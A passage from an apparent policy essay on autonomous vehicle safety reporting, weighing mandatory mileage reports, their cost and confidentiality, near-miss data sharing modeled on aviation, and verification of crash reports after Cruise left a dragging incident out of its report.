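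Compulsory mileage reports would fix that. The main argument against them is the burden on companies. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report driverless crashes and allows two hours for each report. If each company also spent two hours a month reporting its miles, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 per cent, to what the whole order requires now. At NHTSA's labour cost of about $126 an hour, each company would spend around $3,000 a year. Breaking the miles down by city, road type and software version would cost more at first, though a company that tracks its cars by satellite should be able to automate most of it.

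The existing reporting burden may also be smaller than NHTSA assumes. NHTSA expects about 5,400 driverless crash reports a year, nearly six times the number of crashes the California State Assembly counted.

Carmakers have also raised concerns about the reporting burden. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, disputed NHTSA's estimates and asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to file urgent reports. The request has some merit, since a lawyer and two managers may have to check a report over a weekend. Consumer Reports, by contrast, told NHTSA that oversight needs to rely on mandatory incident reporting.

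Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because a detailed narrative can reveal how a company's software makes decisions, and weekly mileage by district could show competitors where its customers are. Neither concern justifies hiding everything. Quarterly mileage for a whole city reveals little, and Waymo already publishes mileage by city. A company could also redact the description of its prediction software but still disclose that its car hit a cyclist. NHTSA already asks companies to limit their confidentiality claims like this, but it would have to reject excessive ones more often.

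Mileage figures could also mislead people about small fleets, because a single crash can make a small fleet's crash rate look terrible. The best answer is to publish the uncertainty with the rate, or to wait until the fleet has driven far enough for its rate to be meaningful.

Near misses need different treatment, because companies that expect punishment for them may stop recording them. American aviation offers a model, in which airlines share flight data with a programme that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. The programme looks for common hazards without identifying individual airlines. In July 2026 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for national data sharing on automated vehicles. But a month earlier NHTSA had withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for safety and transparency, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA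 Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Duffy also wants federal rules to override some state rules. If those included reporting rules, California could lose its mileage and immobilization data before any national replacement existed.

A shared database would not have solved the problem with Cruise, because a company that leaves the worst part out of a crash report could leave it out of the database too. NHTSA rejected independent verification of crash reports in 2026, arguing that it would add work and delay the first warning. But verification could come after that warning. A company could send its own account within five days, as it does now, and for every crash with a serious injury also send the complete recording from 30 seconds before the impact until someone has secured the car. Officials could then have seen the dragging that Cruise left out of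 its report.
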